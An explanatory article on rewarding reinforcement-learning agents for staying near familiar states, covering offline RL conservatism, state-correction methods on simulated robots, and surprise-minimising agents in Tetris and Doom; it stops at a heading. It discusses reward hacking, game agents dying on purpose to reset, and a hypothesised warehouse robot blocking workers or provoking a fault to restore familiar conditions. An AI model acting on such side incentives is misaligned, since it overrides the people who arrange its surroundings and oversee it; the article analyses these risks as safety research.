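# Rewarding AI agents for staying near familiar conditions: is it a general safety property, and what else does it encourage?

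## What it means to reward an agent for staying near familiar conditions

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by scoring what it does. A familiarity reward is a part of that score that rises when the agent's state resembles a reference set of past states, usually those in its training data. Researchers often use such rewards with robots that learn from recorded data, because what a robot has learned becomes unreliable in situations the recordings don't cover. The idea also appeals as a safety measure for AI agents in general, since an agent that stays in known conditions should do fewer things that nobody foresaw. How far that holds depends on details such as whether "conditions" means the agent's own movements or the whole scene in front of its camera.

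### A warehouse robot that learns from a log

Take a robot that carries boxes from shelves to a packing station. At any moment the world is in some state s: where the robot is, how much charge it has, where the boxes, shelves and people are. The robot takes an action a, such as turning left or lifting a box, and the world moves on to a new state, partly by chance. A reward function r(s,a) attaches a number to each step, say 10 points for a delivered box and minus 50 for a collision. The robot's policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Training is a search for a policy with a high return, which is the total reward it can expect over time, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

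J(π) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

Here E is the average over random outcomes, and r₀, r₁, ... are the rewards at successive steps. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away is multiplied by a little over a third. Many methods also learn a value estimate, Q(s,a), which predicts the return if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

Learning by trial and error among shelving and people would be slow and dangerous. Suppose the company instead has six months of logs from robots that human operators drove by remote control. Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy from logged data like this, without acting in the environment during training. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical version as learning for direct deployment, meaning that the learned policy is used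 as it is and the objective doesn't include correcting it later.

The logged states and actions make up the training distribution, and the region they cover is the dataset support. This company's log has many records of wide aisles and daylight but none of a flooded floor. A trained policy has its own distribution, called the occupancy measure. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines it as the expected discounted share of time the policy spends on each state-action pair, and a version for states alone also exists. A familiarity reward is based on the gap between what the policy visits and a reference distribution, which consists of whatever states the designer has picked as familiar. For the warehouse robot, the reference distribution is the log.

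### Why stay near the data

The safety argument starts from the fact that training data don't settle which outcomes are good in unfamiliar situations. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on worktops that were always clear, and then finds a vase on one. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and the training data fit all three. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) makes the same point formally. Shuffling the reward values among states outside the training distribution leaves the rewards on the training data unchanged, so training on that data can't distinguish between the resulting goals.

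A hand-written reward has a similar weakness. The warehouse robot might earn its 10 points whenever a barcode scanner at the packing station reads a box. Each scan in the log corresponds to one delivery, but a robot acting in a way the log doesn't cover could pass the same box by the scanner repeatedly and collect 10 points each time.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (Rezaeifar, Dadashi et al., 2021) describes a more mechanical way that value estimates go wrong. A common method trains the value estimate for a logged step towards the target r + γ max Q(s′,a′), where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over every action a′ the robot could take there. Many of those actions never occur in the log, so the network has no data on their results. Some of its estimates for them are too high, and the maximum selects those. The inflated value then becomes part of the target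 for the previous step, and the error builds up along the episode. A robot that could practise would try the overrated action, get a poor result and revise its estimate, but an offline learner can't try the action, so the error goes uncorrected.

Optimisation makes both problems worse, because it selects for high scores and some of the highest scores are mistakes. Laidlaw and colleagues centre their account of reward hacking on this. They use the term for a policy that does well on the reward it is given and badly on the one its designer meant. A rough reward can track the true one quite well over ordinary behaviour, but the trained policy then moves to states and actions where it no longer does.

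If errors lie mostly away from the data, and optimisation tends to move an agent in that direction, then pulling the agent back towards the data should limit the harm. Ni and colleagues call this conservatism and describe it as the dominant design principle of offline reinforcement learning.

The last step is weaker than the ones before it, because the argument shows that mistakes far from the data go unnoticed, but not that everything near the data is fine. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022), which presents a method for keeping robots inside their training distribution, includes the caveat that being there does not guarantee accurate models or policies. For example, if the operators habitually cut corners near pedestrians, cutting corners is familiar. The robot can also end up somewhere strange through no choice of its own. If a pipe bursts and floods the aisle,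 a reward for staying near the data won't have taught the robot how to drive through water. Ni and colleagues warn that conservative objectives rarely train a policy on states outside the distribution, so it may turn brittle when uncertainty matters most.

*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea beyond logged data by training agents in games and simulated robots on a reward for predictable states. The paper closes by suggesting, as future work, a possible further use in "mitigating reward misspecification by disincentivizing any unusual behavior", but it doesn't test this. The reward scores states, though, and a state can be unusual for reasons other than the agent's behaviour, such as someone else moving the shelves.

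### Three formulas

Write p(s) for the probability that a model of the reference distribution gives to state s. The simplest familiarity reward adds its logarithm to the task reward at every step:

r(s,a) + α log p(s)

The quantity −log p(s) measures how surprising a state is, so this term rewards the robot for being in unsurprising states, and the weight α sets how strongly. Suppose the main aisle has probability 0.1 and the loading dock 0.001. The logarithms differ by about 4.6, so with α at 0.5 the robot gets about 2.3 points less for each step at the dock than for a step in the aisle. A box that earns 10 points justifies a short trip there but not a long one. Berseth and colleagues use this form when they combine their reward with a task reward, and choose α so that the two terms have similar magnitude. Rezaeifar and colleagues use a similar form, r(s,a) − b(s,a), which subtracts the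 novelty bonus that exploration research adds to send agents towards new things. The bonus b is small for known pairs of state and action and large for unknown ones.

A different approach scores the policy's whole pattern of visits. With d for the policy's occupancy measure over states, the objective becomes

J(π) − λ D(d ‖ p)

where D is a divergence, a number that is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they separate, and λ is again a weight. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the sum over states of d(s) log[d(s)/p(s)]. The chi-squared divergence, whose square root Laidlaw and colleagues put into their objective, is the sum of d(s)[d(s)/p(s) − 1]. If the robot spends a tenth of its time at the dock, a hundred times the reference share, the dock contributes about 0.46 to the Kullback–Leibler figure and 9.9 to the chi-squared one, so the choice of divergence matters a good deal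 for rare states. A divergence also penalises spending too much time in a familiar place, whereas the log-density reward alone can draw an agent into the few likeliest states, a collapse that *Escaping Offline Pessimism* (2026) mentions as a known problem.

The strictest version sets a floor in place of a price:

maximise J(π) subject to p(s) ≥ c at every step

Kang and colleagues write the condition for pairs of state and action as P(s,a) ≥ c, so a robot can't make up for a step below the threshold by delivering more boxes. Under a penalty, the robot will take that step if a trick earns enough reward to outweigh the penalty, and a designer who raises the penalty's weight to prevent this also gives up useful work. Research on offline reinforcement learning has found both problems with penalties on actions. *LASER* (2026) notes that the weight needs tuning for each task and dataset. *ReFORM*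 (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2026) argues that a distance penalty limits improvement and still may not keep the policy from actions outside the data. It instead uses a support constraint, which lets the policy shift probability freely among the actions that the log covers but assign none to the rest.

The formulas are more closely related than they look. Rezaeifar and colleagues show that subtracting a novelty bonus is a limiting case of a Kullback–Leibler penalty towards a policy built from that bonus. The choice of formula matters much less than what goes into p and where the term appears in training.

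### Choices that change what the reward encourages

A reference can stay fixed, as the log does, or move. If the company repaints the warehouse floor, every camera image becomes less probable under p and stays that way until the old floor is restored, however long the robot works on the new one. Berseth and colleagues instead refit their model as the agent goes along, optionally starting it from example data, so the new floor would soon count as normal. But an agent with a moving reference can make conditions familiar by arranging them and staying put. They give the example of a robot in changeable weather that builds a shelter. The building work is unfamiliar at first, but the steady interior later brings enough reward to make up for it. The warehouse robot might do something similar by placing a pallet across the end of a busy aisle.

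The reward also depends on what a state contains. If p covers only the robot's joint angles, speed and tilt, familiarity amounts to not falling over, and rearranging the building doesn't affect the score. If p covers the full camera image, the shelves and the people also have to look familiar. Berseth and colleagues observe that the choice of representation strongly influences what a surprise-minimising agent does, and they see this as a possible way to design tasks. Of the design choices, this one probably matters most for safety, and it can be made by default when an engineer feeds the density model whatever the sensors produce.

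Many methods compare only actions, penalising the robot for departing from what the operators did in the same state. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this works poorly over long stretches, because a small change in the choice of action at one state can make bad states far more likely later on. A robot that steers one degree left of the operators at every step stays close to them in its actions but eventually hits the racking. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, they point out, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing states. Rules about actions also stop working in states the log never reached, where they might matter most. Ni and colleagues define the supported actions in a state as those that appear in the log with more than some small probability, so a state missing from the log has none. A rule about states still applies on the flooded floor, but it rewards draining the water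 just as much as getting out of it.

The horizon is the least visible of these choices. Designers can apply the familiarity term only as a loss on each training example, which nudges the policy's action towards the logged one, or they can include it in the estimate of future return. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes these two places as the actor, which picks actions, and the critic, which estimates value. For Rezaeifar and colleagues, the placement determined whether the method could work. Subtracting the bonus from the logged reward achieves almost nothing, because every logged state-action pair is familiar and its bonus is near zero. They instead subtract it from the value of the next action, which gives the target r + γ max[Q(s′,a′) − b(s′,a′)], so the penalty reaches actions that are not in the log.

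Kang and colleagues give another reason to look ahead. A robot that checks only whether its next step is familiar can enter a familiar state that has no familiar way out, such as a ramp too steep to stop on. They instead score each step by the least familiar point on the best path that continues from it. This makes the robot more reliable, but it also makes its choices depend on how familiar the world will be later, and an agent that can do more than carry boxes might have several ways to influence that.

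### Two things that go by the name of conservatism

Most people who want conservative agents want them to be cautious about their own actions. Plaut wants an agent that notices an unfamiliar situation and then asks for help or takes a safe fallback action. *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs* compares this to a human assistant who, when surprised or torn, does only what seems clearly good in all respects or, better, stops and asks. The Alignment Forum text *conservative concept* gives the example of a box-moving game agent that can fly but stays on the ground because the human players in its training examples did. This conservatism is meant to catch cases where another safety measure has a loophole. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, design an agent that becomes averse to novel schemes and hands control to a mentor when its predicted value drops too low.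 None of these proposals gives the agent a stake in how other people arrange its surroundings, such as where the foreman puts the shelves.

Staying near the data isn't quite the same as caution. If no operator pressed the emergency stop in six months, a penalty on unfamiliar actions discourages pressing it. Ni and colleagues note more generally that an action missing from the data is uncertain, not necessarily bad.

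The other meaning is a preference that the world stay as it was. This preference has some merit, because people arranged the warehouse that way for reasons. *ai learn to be conservative then learn to be less so* connects learning to be conservative with learning human values, on the assumption that the status quo carries implicit information. Research on side effects calls a related idea "conservative agency", which *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) traces back to penalties on irreversible or large changes to the environment. These penalties, called impact measures, compare the world with a baseline, which a designer can choose so that other people's changes don't count against the agent. A familiarity reward doesn't make this distinction, because log p(s) is the same whether the robot or the foreman moved the shelf.

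Suppose the reference is fixed, p covers the camera image, and the manager plans a new shelving layout that makes every image a hundred times less probable. With α at 0.5, the robot loses 2.3 points per step, and with γ at 0.99, its total future loss is about 230 points, as much as 23 immediate deliveries. The robot could avoid up to that much loss by blocking the work crew or putting the shelves back at night. If the new layout falls below a hard floor c, a policy that could prevent the change would have to do so to satisfy the constraint. Interference is preventing a change that the agent did not cause, because the change would lower its reward. Here the motive for interference would be a side incentive, a reason to act that the reward creates and its designer did not intend.

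The robot would act on this reason only if it had the means and its training found the strategy. Nobody has yet tested a highly capable agent with a familiarity reward, so the evidence consists of measurements on smaller systems, derivations like the one above, and analogies. We need to use this evidence to judge whether the reward really makes an agent cautious about its own actions where its training no longer guides it, and whether it also produces an unintended preference for keeping the world as it was.

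## Robots trained from logged data and steered back towards it

Researchers have tried the idea most directly on simulated robots. Three appear in many papers: the Hopper, a single leg that has to hop forwards without falling; the two-legged Walker2d; and the Halfcheetah, a flat running figure. They run in the MuJoCo physics simulator, and the public D4RL collection supplies logs of their movements, up to a million steps each. A "random" log comes from an untrained policy, a "medium" log from a policy about a third as good as an expert, and an "expert" log from a fully trained one. A "medium-expert" log mixes equal numbers of medium and expert steps.

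Even a log of a million steps leaves some states uncovered. In *State Deviation Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2022) point out that the Halfcheetah starts each episode in a random posture described by 17 numbers, while its log contains only about 1,000 starting states. The robot will probably start in a state that isn't in the log. Being conservative about actions, as Ni and colleagues describe, does little for a robot already in an unfamiliar state. If most logged robots went up when they met a wall, a robot that starts slightly off their routes may also go up, and drift further from the data with each step.

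### Practising small accidents

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, state deviation correction, creates small accidents from the log and trains the policy to undo them. It needs two models, both fitted to the log. A dynamics model M predicts the next state from a state and an action. A transition model U predicts the next state from the current state alone, so it captures where the logged behaviour usually leads. Each round of training then has five steps:

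1. Take a logged state s and add a little random noise to get a displaced state ŝ = s + βε, where ε is a draw from a normal distribution and β is a small constant.
2. Let the policy pick an action in ŝ.
3. Use M to predict where that action leads.
4. Use U to generate a next state from the original, undisplaced s.
5. Adjust the policy so that the two predicted states move closer together.

Suppose the log shows Walker2d leaning forward by 5 degrees and, a moment later, by 4. The method tips the robot to 7 degrees and trains it to choose an action that still brings it to about 4.

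The policy has to earn reward as well, so the loss that training minimises has two parts (leaving out the averages over the log):

L = −Q(s,a) + α [ MMD( M(ŝ, π(ŝ)), U(s) ) − η ]

Q is the value estimate from the previous section. It is learned with conservative Q-learning, a standard method that lowers the estimates for actions missing from the log. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures the distance between two small batches of predicted states. The method allows a distance of up to η, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.05. The weight α adjusts automatically during training.

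Performance depends heavily on the size of the noise, β. If β is too small, the policy is never trained on unfamiliar states and fails when it reaches one. If β is too large, the target state is too far away to guide the policy, and performance drops again. The method therefore teaches recovery only from states near the logged data, and the warehouse robot's flooded aisle is probably well outside that range.

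Predicting a whole next state is hard when the state has many dimensions. Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023), in *Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid having to do this by training an inverse dynamics model, which takes two successive states and outputs the action that connects them. They displace the first state, keep the logged next state as the destination, and train the policy towards the action the inverse model outputs. They prove that, under some smoothness assumptions, this gives the same policy as matching the distribution of next states directly. However, the displaced examples keep the logged action as their label, and it is only roughly right from the displaced state, which is another reason to expect the method to suit small displacements.

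Mao and colleagues (2024) developed a correction method that steers the robot towards familiar next states with high expected returns, rather than treating all logged states as equally good.

The most recent version comes closest to a familiarity reward. Jiang, Jiang and Tan (2026), in *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, drop the target state and credit the policy with the log-density of the next state in the data. This is the simplest familiarity reward, log p(s), applied one step ahead. They clip the score at a threshold because they want the robot to be in sufficiently familiar states and see no benefit in it seeking out the most familiar one.

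### What happens after a knock

Zhang and colleagues first tested their method on a map where the agent has to get around an obstacle to reach a goal. Every logged route started at a height of 0.8 or below, and the test routes started between 0.8 and 0.9. Over five runs, the corrected policy did far better than conservative Q-learning and BEAR, a method that keeps the policy's actions close to the logged ones. The other two methods mostly followed the logged behaviour and failed from the new starting points.

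In a harder test, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained the three robots on medium-expert logs, then forced them to take random actions for 5, 10 or 20 steps to throw them off balance. They describe this as simulating an external force, although the disturbance is noise in the robot's own actions. The table gives scores without a disturbance and after 20 random steps, averaged over four training runs. A random policy scores about 0 on this scale and an expert about 100.

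| Robot | Conservative Q-learning | State deviation correction | Inverse dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah | 62.4 → 42.1 | 101.3 → 83.3 | 94.7 → 91.7 |
| Walker2d | 98.7 → 52.0 | 105.3 → 95.6 | 114.3 → 110.1 |
| Hopper | 111.0 → 54.4 | 112.9 → 89.2 | 113.1 → 106.1 |

The Hopper lost half its score without correction and about 6% with the inverse-dynamics method. After 5 random steps, the Hopper's scores under the three methods were 110.4, 112.0 and 111.4, so the correction made almost no difference for very small disturbances.

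In their 2026 paper, Jiang and colleagues repeated the test with medium logs, which contain less skilled behaviour. After 20 random steps, the Hopper scored 75.5 with state deviation correction, 89.5 with the new density method and 94.7 with a version of the inverse-dynamics method that uses ten value estimates. The density method did better on the Halfcheetah, 54.6 against 50.8, and the two methods were level on Walker2d. They also found that the problem shrinks as the log grows, which makes sense because a bigger log leaves fewer unfamiliar states nearby.

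Some of the comparisons look unreliable. Zhang and colleagues also trained on mixtures of expert and random steps. On Walker2d, state deviation correction scored 65.9 against 81.5 for conservative Q-learning when 60% of the steps were random, but 85.5 against 48.3 when 70% were. It's hard to see why slightly more random data would reverse the order, and four training runs per method may be too few. The Halfcheetah results are more consistent, with state deviation correction ahead in all five mixtures.

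Researchers have applied similar methods to physical robots. *Back to the Manifold* (2022) adds a recovery policy that moves the robot towards states with a higher estimated density in the training data. *Latent Policy Barrier* (Sun and Song, 2025) corrects camera-guided robots while they are running. A dynamics model predicts future states in a compressed form, and the method adjusts the robot's actions to keep the predicted states among those in the expert demonstrations. Sun and Song report better robustness in simulation and on real hardware, without extra human corrections.

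Robot policies in general are still weak at recovery. *RoboRecover* (2026) tested six policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks. Every policy succeeded at least 85.17% of the time from the standard starting positions. When the same tasks resumed from a situation that earlier actions had disturbed, the best policy succeeded 64.40% of the time.

### When the log contains the hazard

These experiments support the fairly narrow claim that steering a robot back towards its data helps it recover from small disturbances when the data are good, and data quality matters as much as the steering.

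For *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained around 16,000 offline agents, many of them on deliberately wrong rewards: zero for every step, random numbers, or the true reward with its sign flipped. Many of the Hoppers trained on wrong rewards still hopped well, and stayed upright for longer than the policy that had collected the data. Li and colleagues argue that pessimism about unlogged actions works like a constraint never to leave the dataset support. The Hopper's recordings stop when it falls, so a policy has to avoid falling to stay inside the data for a long time.

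The Halfcheetah's recordings all last 1,000 steps, however well it runs, so staying inside that log doesn't favour good running. Agents trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the logged behaviour. The Hopper agents had learned something useful because of the way people collected their data.

The paper's safety guarantee also depends on what the log contains. An offline agent will, with high probability, visit only safe states if the log covers only safe states and some safe policy can stay within it. Li and colleagues tested this on SafetyGymnasium, a benchmark whose logs include unsafe steps, each marked with a cost. Before training, they deleted every step with a non-zero cost. The resulting agents mostly kept costs low, except on a group of circling tasks, where other methods also struggled.

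Without that deletion, the dataset support would have included the hazardous states. State deviation correction takes its targets from wherever the logged robots went next, so a robot knocked off course beside a hazard could learn to "recover" into it. The designer can filter out such states only if someone has labelled them. SafetyGymnasium supplies the labels, but the warehouse company's log doesn't record when operators cut corners near pedestrians. Li and colleagues also warn that a log's bias can conflict with what the user wants, and then even the correct reward won't produce the right behaviour.

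### Why these robots had little reason to interfere

None of the perturbation tests could provide much evidence about whether a familiarity reward makes an agent resist changes to its surroundings. The Hopper's state consists of its own posture and speed, and the ground under it never changes. Gravity acts on the robot whatever it does, but no other agent moves things around, so the robot has nobody to obstruct. The policy also cannot affect when the random actions occur.

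Most work with real robots has had the same limitation. *Interactive Diffusion Policy* (2026) notes that in earlier recovery methods, including Sun and Song's, the policy's own error causes the unfamiliar state. The paper adapts Sun and Song's method to spaces shared with people, and trains the dynamics model on states that arise when the robot swerves to avoid something.

The simulated robots also can't change what counts as familiar. Both models in state deviation correction learn from a fixed log, and only the policy is used after training, so nothing scores familiarity while the robot runs. Sun and Song's robots fall somewhere between these and the self-refitting agents of Berseth and colleagues, because they are scored at run time but against fixed demonstrations. Their state comes from camera images, so a moved object could make it unfamiliar. Such a robot would therefore be a much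 better place to look for side incentives than a Hopper.

Then there is the horizon. Zhang and colleagues predict a single step ahead, where their model is most accurate, and add the correction to the policy's training loss. They don't add it to the reward. The warehouse example shows how much this matters. Suppose the company has moved the shelves and the robot has two options. It can carry on working, with log p(s) at −3 on every step from now on, or it can spend ten steps at −5 dragging a shelf back and then have −1 on every step after that. A one-step loss compares −3 with −5 and prefers to carry on. A familiarity reward adds up the future:

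carry on: −3 (1 + γ + γ² + …) = −300

drag the shelf back: −5 (1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − 1 (γ¹⁰ + γ¹¹ + …) ≈ −138

with γ at 0.99. On familiarity alone, the second agent should move the shelf. The numbers are invented, but the same reversal can happen whenever restoring the old conditions takes several unfamiliar steps and pays off later. The short horizon isn't complete protection, because a change that the robot could undo in a single action would be worth undoing even under a one-step loss.

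The actual methods are also slightly less short-sighted than this comparison suggests. Jiang and colleagues' 2023 paper includes a variant that adds the preference for familiar states to the value estimates, and value training can carry that preference back to earlier decisions. Their 2026 method, however, trains its values on the task reward alone. The pessimism that Li and colleagues analyse explicitly pulls the agent towards the data over the long term. But they don't list conservative Q-learning among the algorithms their proofs cover, and conservative Q-learning failed almost completely on Walker2d when given wrong rewards. It is unclear how much of that long-term pull the corrected robots inherit from conservative Q-learning.

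*You Only Live Once* (2022) uses a true long-horizon familiarity reward. It gives an agent some prior data and a single attempt at a task in a changed environment, and lets it continue learning during the attempt. The reward is higher in states that resemble the prior data and, among those, in states closer to the goal. Agents that relied on ordinary fine-tuning could drift indefinitely once they had left the data, whereas the familiarity reward guided the agent back over many steps. A warehouse robot that skids into an unfamiliar corner would need the same kind of reward, since the way out may first lead through states that look worse. But an agent that will accept ten bad steps to get out of a corner can also accept them to return a moved shelf to its familiar place.

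## Agents rewarded for avoiding surprise in games and simulated robots

The Hopper's surroundings never changed, so it had nothing to protect or restore. Berseth and colleagues tested a familiarity reward in simulated worlds that change on their own, where blocks fall, monsters throw fireballs and boxes hit the robot. In most experiments, the agent had no other goal. Their method, SMiRL (surprise minimising reinforcement learning), uses familiarity itself as the reward, so the agent learns to pursue it over a whole episode. The worlds are small, but they come closer than the robot experiments to showing what such a reward encourages.

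### A reference that moves during the episode

The agent usually starts an episode without a reference distribution. After every step, the method adds the new state to a list and refits a density model to the list. The reward is the log-probability of the next state under that model:

rₜ = log p(sₜ | θₜ₋₁)

Here θₜ₋₁ stands for the model's parameters, fitted to the states seen earlier in the same episode. In Tetris, the board has 40 cells, and θ holds the share of past boards in which each cell was full. Suppose a cell near the top has been full 5% of the time. Finding it empty contributes log 0.95, about −0.05, and finding it full contributes log 0.05, about −3. A cell that is full half the time contributes about −0.69 either way. The agent therefore does best when each cell is almost always full or almost always empty. *Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos* (Berseth, 2020) describes how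 the model comes to assign high probability to blocks mainly in the bottom row, which encourages the agent to clear lines before blocks pile up. For Doom and the simulated robots, the model is a bell curve for each observed quantity, sometimes after a neural network has compressed the observation.

Because the model is refitted during the game, the same board can earn one reward early on and a different one later, and a policy that sees only the board can't tell which to expect. Berseth and colleagues therefore give the policy an augmented state (sₜ, θₜ, t), which adds the model's parameters and the number of steps so far. The reward is then a fixed function of what the policy sees, so standard learning algorithms work. The policy can also learn how its actions will change θ. As Berseth points out, the agent can then earn reward either by going to states that are already familiar or by acting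 so that its later states will be familiar.

In the long run, this reward pushes the agent towards low entropy. The entropy H(d) of a distribution d is the average of −log d(s), which is zero if the agent is always in the same state and grows as its states spread out. For any model p,

average of −log p(s) = H(d) + KL(d ‖ p)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence is never negative, so the average surprise can't be less than the entropy, and an agent with low average surprise must have low entropy too. The two are equal only when the model matches the true distribution.

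They can differ greatly, because the d in this argument describes where the agent is at a given step across many episodes, while the model learns from a single episode. A robot that patrols the same long route every day, passing each spot at the same second, is perfectly predictable, and its entropy at each step is zero. SMiRL would still penalise each new stretch of the route, because the robot hasn't been there yet that day. The reward favours repetition, which is a stronger condition than predictability.

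With a moving reference, a repainted warehouse floor comes to count as normal, and how quickly depends on how much history the model holds. Suppose the model counts how often each condition has occurred, and a robot has spent 100 steps in one shelf layout when the manager introduces another. After 10 steps the new layout makes up 10 of the 110 steps recorded, for a reward of −2.4 per step. The reward is −0.7 after 100 steps and −0.1 after 900, so the robot soon has little to gain from restoring the old layout. But if the robot had a million steps of history in the old layout, the reward after 900 steps would still be about −7. An agent with a long memory therefore behaves much like one with a fixed reference. Berseth and colleagues kept memories short by resetting the model every episode, and they leave long unbroken runs to future work.

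### Tetris, Doom and a robot on a cliff

The main comparison was with two novelty-seeking methods, ICM and RND, which reward an agent for reaching states that its neural networks predict badly. Another comparison used an "oracle" agent trained on the real task reward.

The Tetris version used a board four cells wide and pieces of three squares. After 3,000 rounds of training, the surprise minimiser played almost perfectly and stopped losing games, matching the oracle. The novelty seekers built increasingly varied piles, and their scores got worse. In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, TakeCover and DefendTheLine, enemies throw fireballs at the player. The surprise minimiser learned to dodge them, while the novelty seekers did worse as training went on. Berseth and colleagues averaged the Tetris and Doom results over six training runs with different random starting conditions.

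The balance tasks used 12 random seeds and a two-dimensional, two-legged robot whose state consists of its joint angles and the speeds of its limbs. In Cliff, the robot starts at an edge, moving forwards at one metre per second, and it learned to brace itself against the ground. In Treadmill, the platform carries the robot backwards, and it learned to jump forwards. In Pedestal, the robot has to stay on a narrow stand while random forces push it and boxes fly at it. The reward for avoiding surprise reduced falls in all three tasks, whereas novelty-seeking agents jumped off the cliff and the pedestal.

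A robot learning to walk also improved faster and fell less when it received this reward alongside an ordinary task reward. It did better still when the researchers started the density model with eight recordings of walking, each 256 steps long. This setup resembles the one used for the robots in the previous section, because the reference is good movement data and the state covers only the robot's body.

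An appendix reports that agents in Doom learned to get killed as quickly as possible, because a new episode would return them to a familiar starting state. The researchers had to turn on "god mode", which makes the player invulnerable. In Tetris, an agent could end the game early by stacking its pieces in a single tower. The reward there is a sum of logarithms of probabilities, so it can never be above zero, and each extra step either lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. The researchers fixed this with a "soft reset", which empties the board after a loss but continues the episode with the same density model.

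The survival behaviour in these games therefore depended partly on the researchers removing an easier way to avoid surprise. In the balance tasks, however, the reward still reduced falls in Cliff and Pedestal when they fixed the episode length, although Treadmill became harder to learn. An agent outside a game might have a similar incentive if a restart returned it to familiar conditions. For example, it might provoke a fault that makes an operator reset it.

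### Stable and unstable worlds

SMiRL is meant for unstable environments, where unexpected things happen even if the agent does nothing purposeful. In stable ones, little changes unless the agent causes it. Berseth and colleagues measured how unstable each environment was by training a surprise minimiser and a novelty seeker in it, then comparing the entropy of each agent's states with that of a random agent's. The sum of the two differences is their "relative entropy gap", and a more negative sum indicates a more unstable environment. The table gives some of their results, from three seeds.

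| Environment | Novelty seeker minus random | Surprise minimiser minus random | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom: DefendTheLine | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | +1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Assault | +11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
| Space Invaders | +1.9 | −10.2 | −8.3 |
| Carnival | +20.4 | −23.1 | −2.7 |
| Gravitar | +30.8 | −26.5 | +4.3 |
| Berzerk | +17.2 | −2.9 | +14.3 |

In DefendTheLine, a random player already sees about as much variety as a novelty seeker can find, so the only way to change the entropy much is to reduce it. Berzerk is the opposite case. An environment can count as fairly stable and still leave a surprise minimiser a lot of entropy to remove. Gravitar has a positive sum, which marks it as fairly stable, yet the surprise minimiser lowered its entropy by 26.5, more than twice as much as in Tetris. Comparisons between games are rough, because entropy depends on how many quantities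 the state contains.

Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, built two simple worlds that differ in whether anything besides the agent moves. In Maze, nothing else moves, and the agent trained to minimise surprise stood still. In Butterflies, insects fly about at random until the agent catches them, and the same kind of agent caught them, which left fewer things moving. An agent trained to maximise surprise explored the maze and avoided the butterflies.

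The proposed solution was an agent that chooses between the two goals. At the start of each episode, a simple selection algorithm decides whether to reward or penalise surprise. It judges the choice by how far the entropy at the end of the episode is above or below a random agent's. Over five seeds, the adaptive agent settled on seeking surprise in Maze and avoiding it in Tetris and in the larger version of Butterflies, where it caught more than half the insects. In some standard games, such as Seaquest and Space Invaders, control over entropy was only weakly related to the score. The selection rule also favours whichever goal gives the agent more influence over how varied its environment is. That may help it learn skills, but it doesn't suit an agent that is supposed to leave other people's surroundings alone.

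More recent experiments make the butterfly result look less clear-cut. In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) ran SMiRL on the small versions of both worlds, using 15 seeds. The agent almost never reached the maze exit (its peak success rate was 0.01). In Butterflies, it caught 2.71 insects per episode, compared with 2.29 for a random agent and 3.26 for RND, a novelty-seeking method. Their training runs were much shorter (250,000 steps rather than 10 million), and Hugessen and colleagues had already found that even a random agent catches most of the insects on the small map. The evidence that the reward teaches an agent to remove moving things therefore comes mainly from the large map.

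Furutanpey and Dustdar also tried rewarding agents for surprise they could learn to explain and penalizing them for randomness that remained after learning. The agents reached the maze exit at a peak rate of 0.79, but the rate had fallen to 0.04 by the end of training. The researchers had predicted something like this, because the reward for learning disappears when nothing is left to learn.

### What the agents did to their surroundings

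The robot at the cliff edge reduced surprise by controlling its own body, and the Doom player mostly did it by moving out of the way, so neither needed to change its surroundings. But the reward is the same however an agent makes its states predictable, and some agents made their surroundings calmer. Berseth and colleagues report that in the Atari game Assault, the surprise-minimising agent hid on the left of the screen and was good at shooting ships. In Carnival, a shooting-gallery game, it reduced the number of moving objects.

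HauntedHouse tests whether an agent will accept unfamiliar conditions now to have less surprise later. Enemies chase the agent through a building, which has a room on the far side that they can't enter. The doors leading there are in different places each episode, so looking for them is surprising. SMiRL alone didn't explore enough to find the room. With an added bonus for visiting new locations, the agent learned to search for the doors, accepting higher surprise early in the episode for much lower surprise later. Dragging a shelf back into place would be worthwhile for the warehouse robot for the same reason, although the agent here escaped the disruption and didn't restore anything.

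In another Tetris experiment, Berseth and colleagues chose an arrangement for the agent to reproduce. Before the game started, they filled the density model's list of past states with a board showing either a box pattern or a checkerboard. The agent then placed its pieces so that the board came to resemble the example. The paper shows this in a few pictures but doesn't measure how closely the boards match. It rightly presents the result as a simple form of imitation. But the same kind of reward could also lead an agent to reproduce a shelf layout from its training data, because the reward contains no information about whether anyone still wants the old arrangement.

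The experiments show that, with a long horizon and a state that includes their surroundings, agents can learn to control those surroundings without a designer asking for it. But shooting ships, catching butterflies and clearing lines are also the goals of the games, so the agents weren't working against anybody. None of the worlds included a person who had changed something for a good reason, and none offered a way to stop the game from introducing new pieces or enemies. Whether an agent would interfere with people is a separate question, which arises in practice when an agent with the same kind of reward sets energy prices for customers.

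### The dark room

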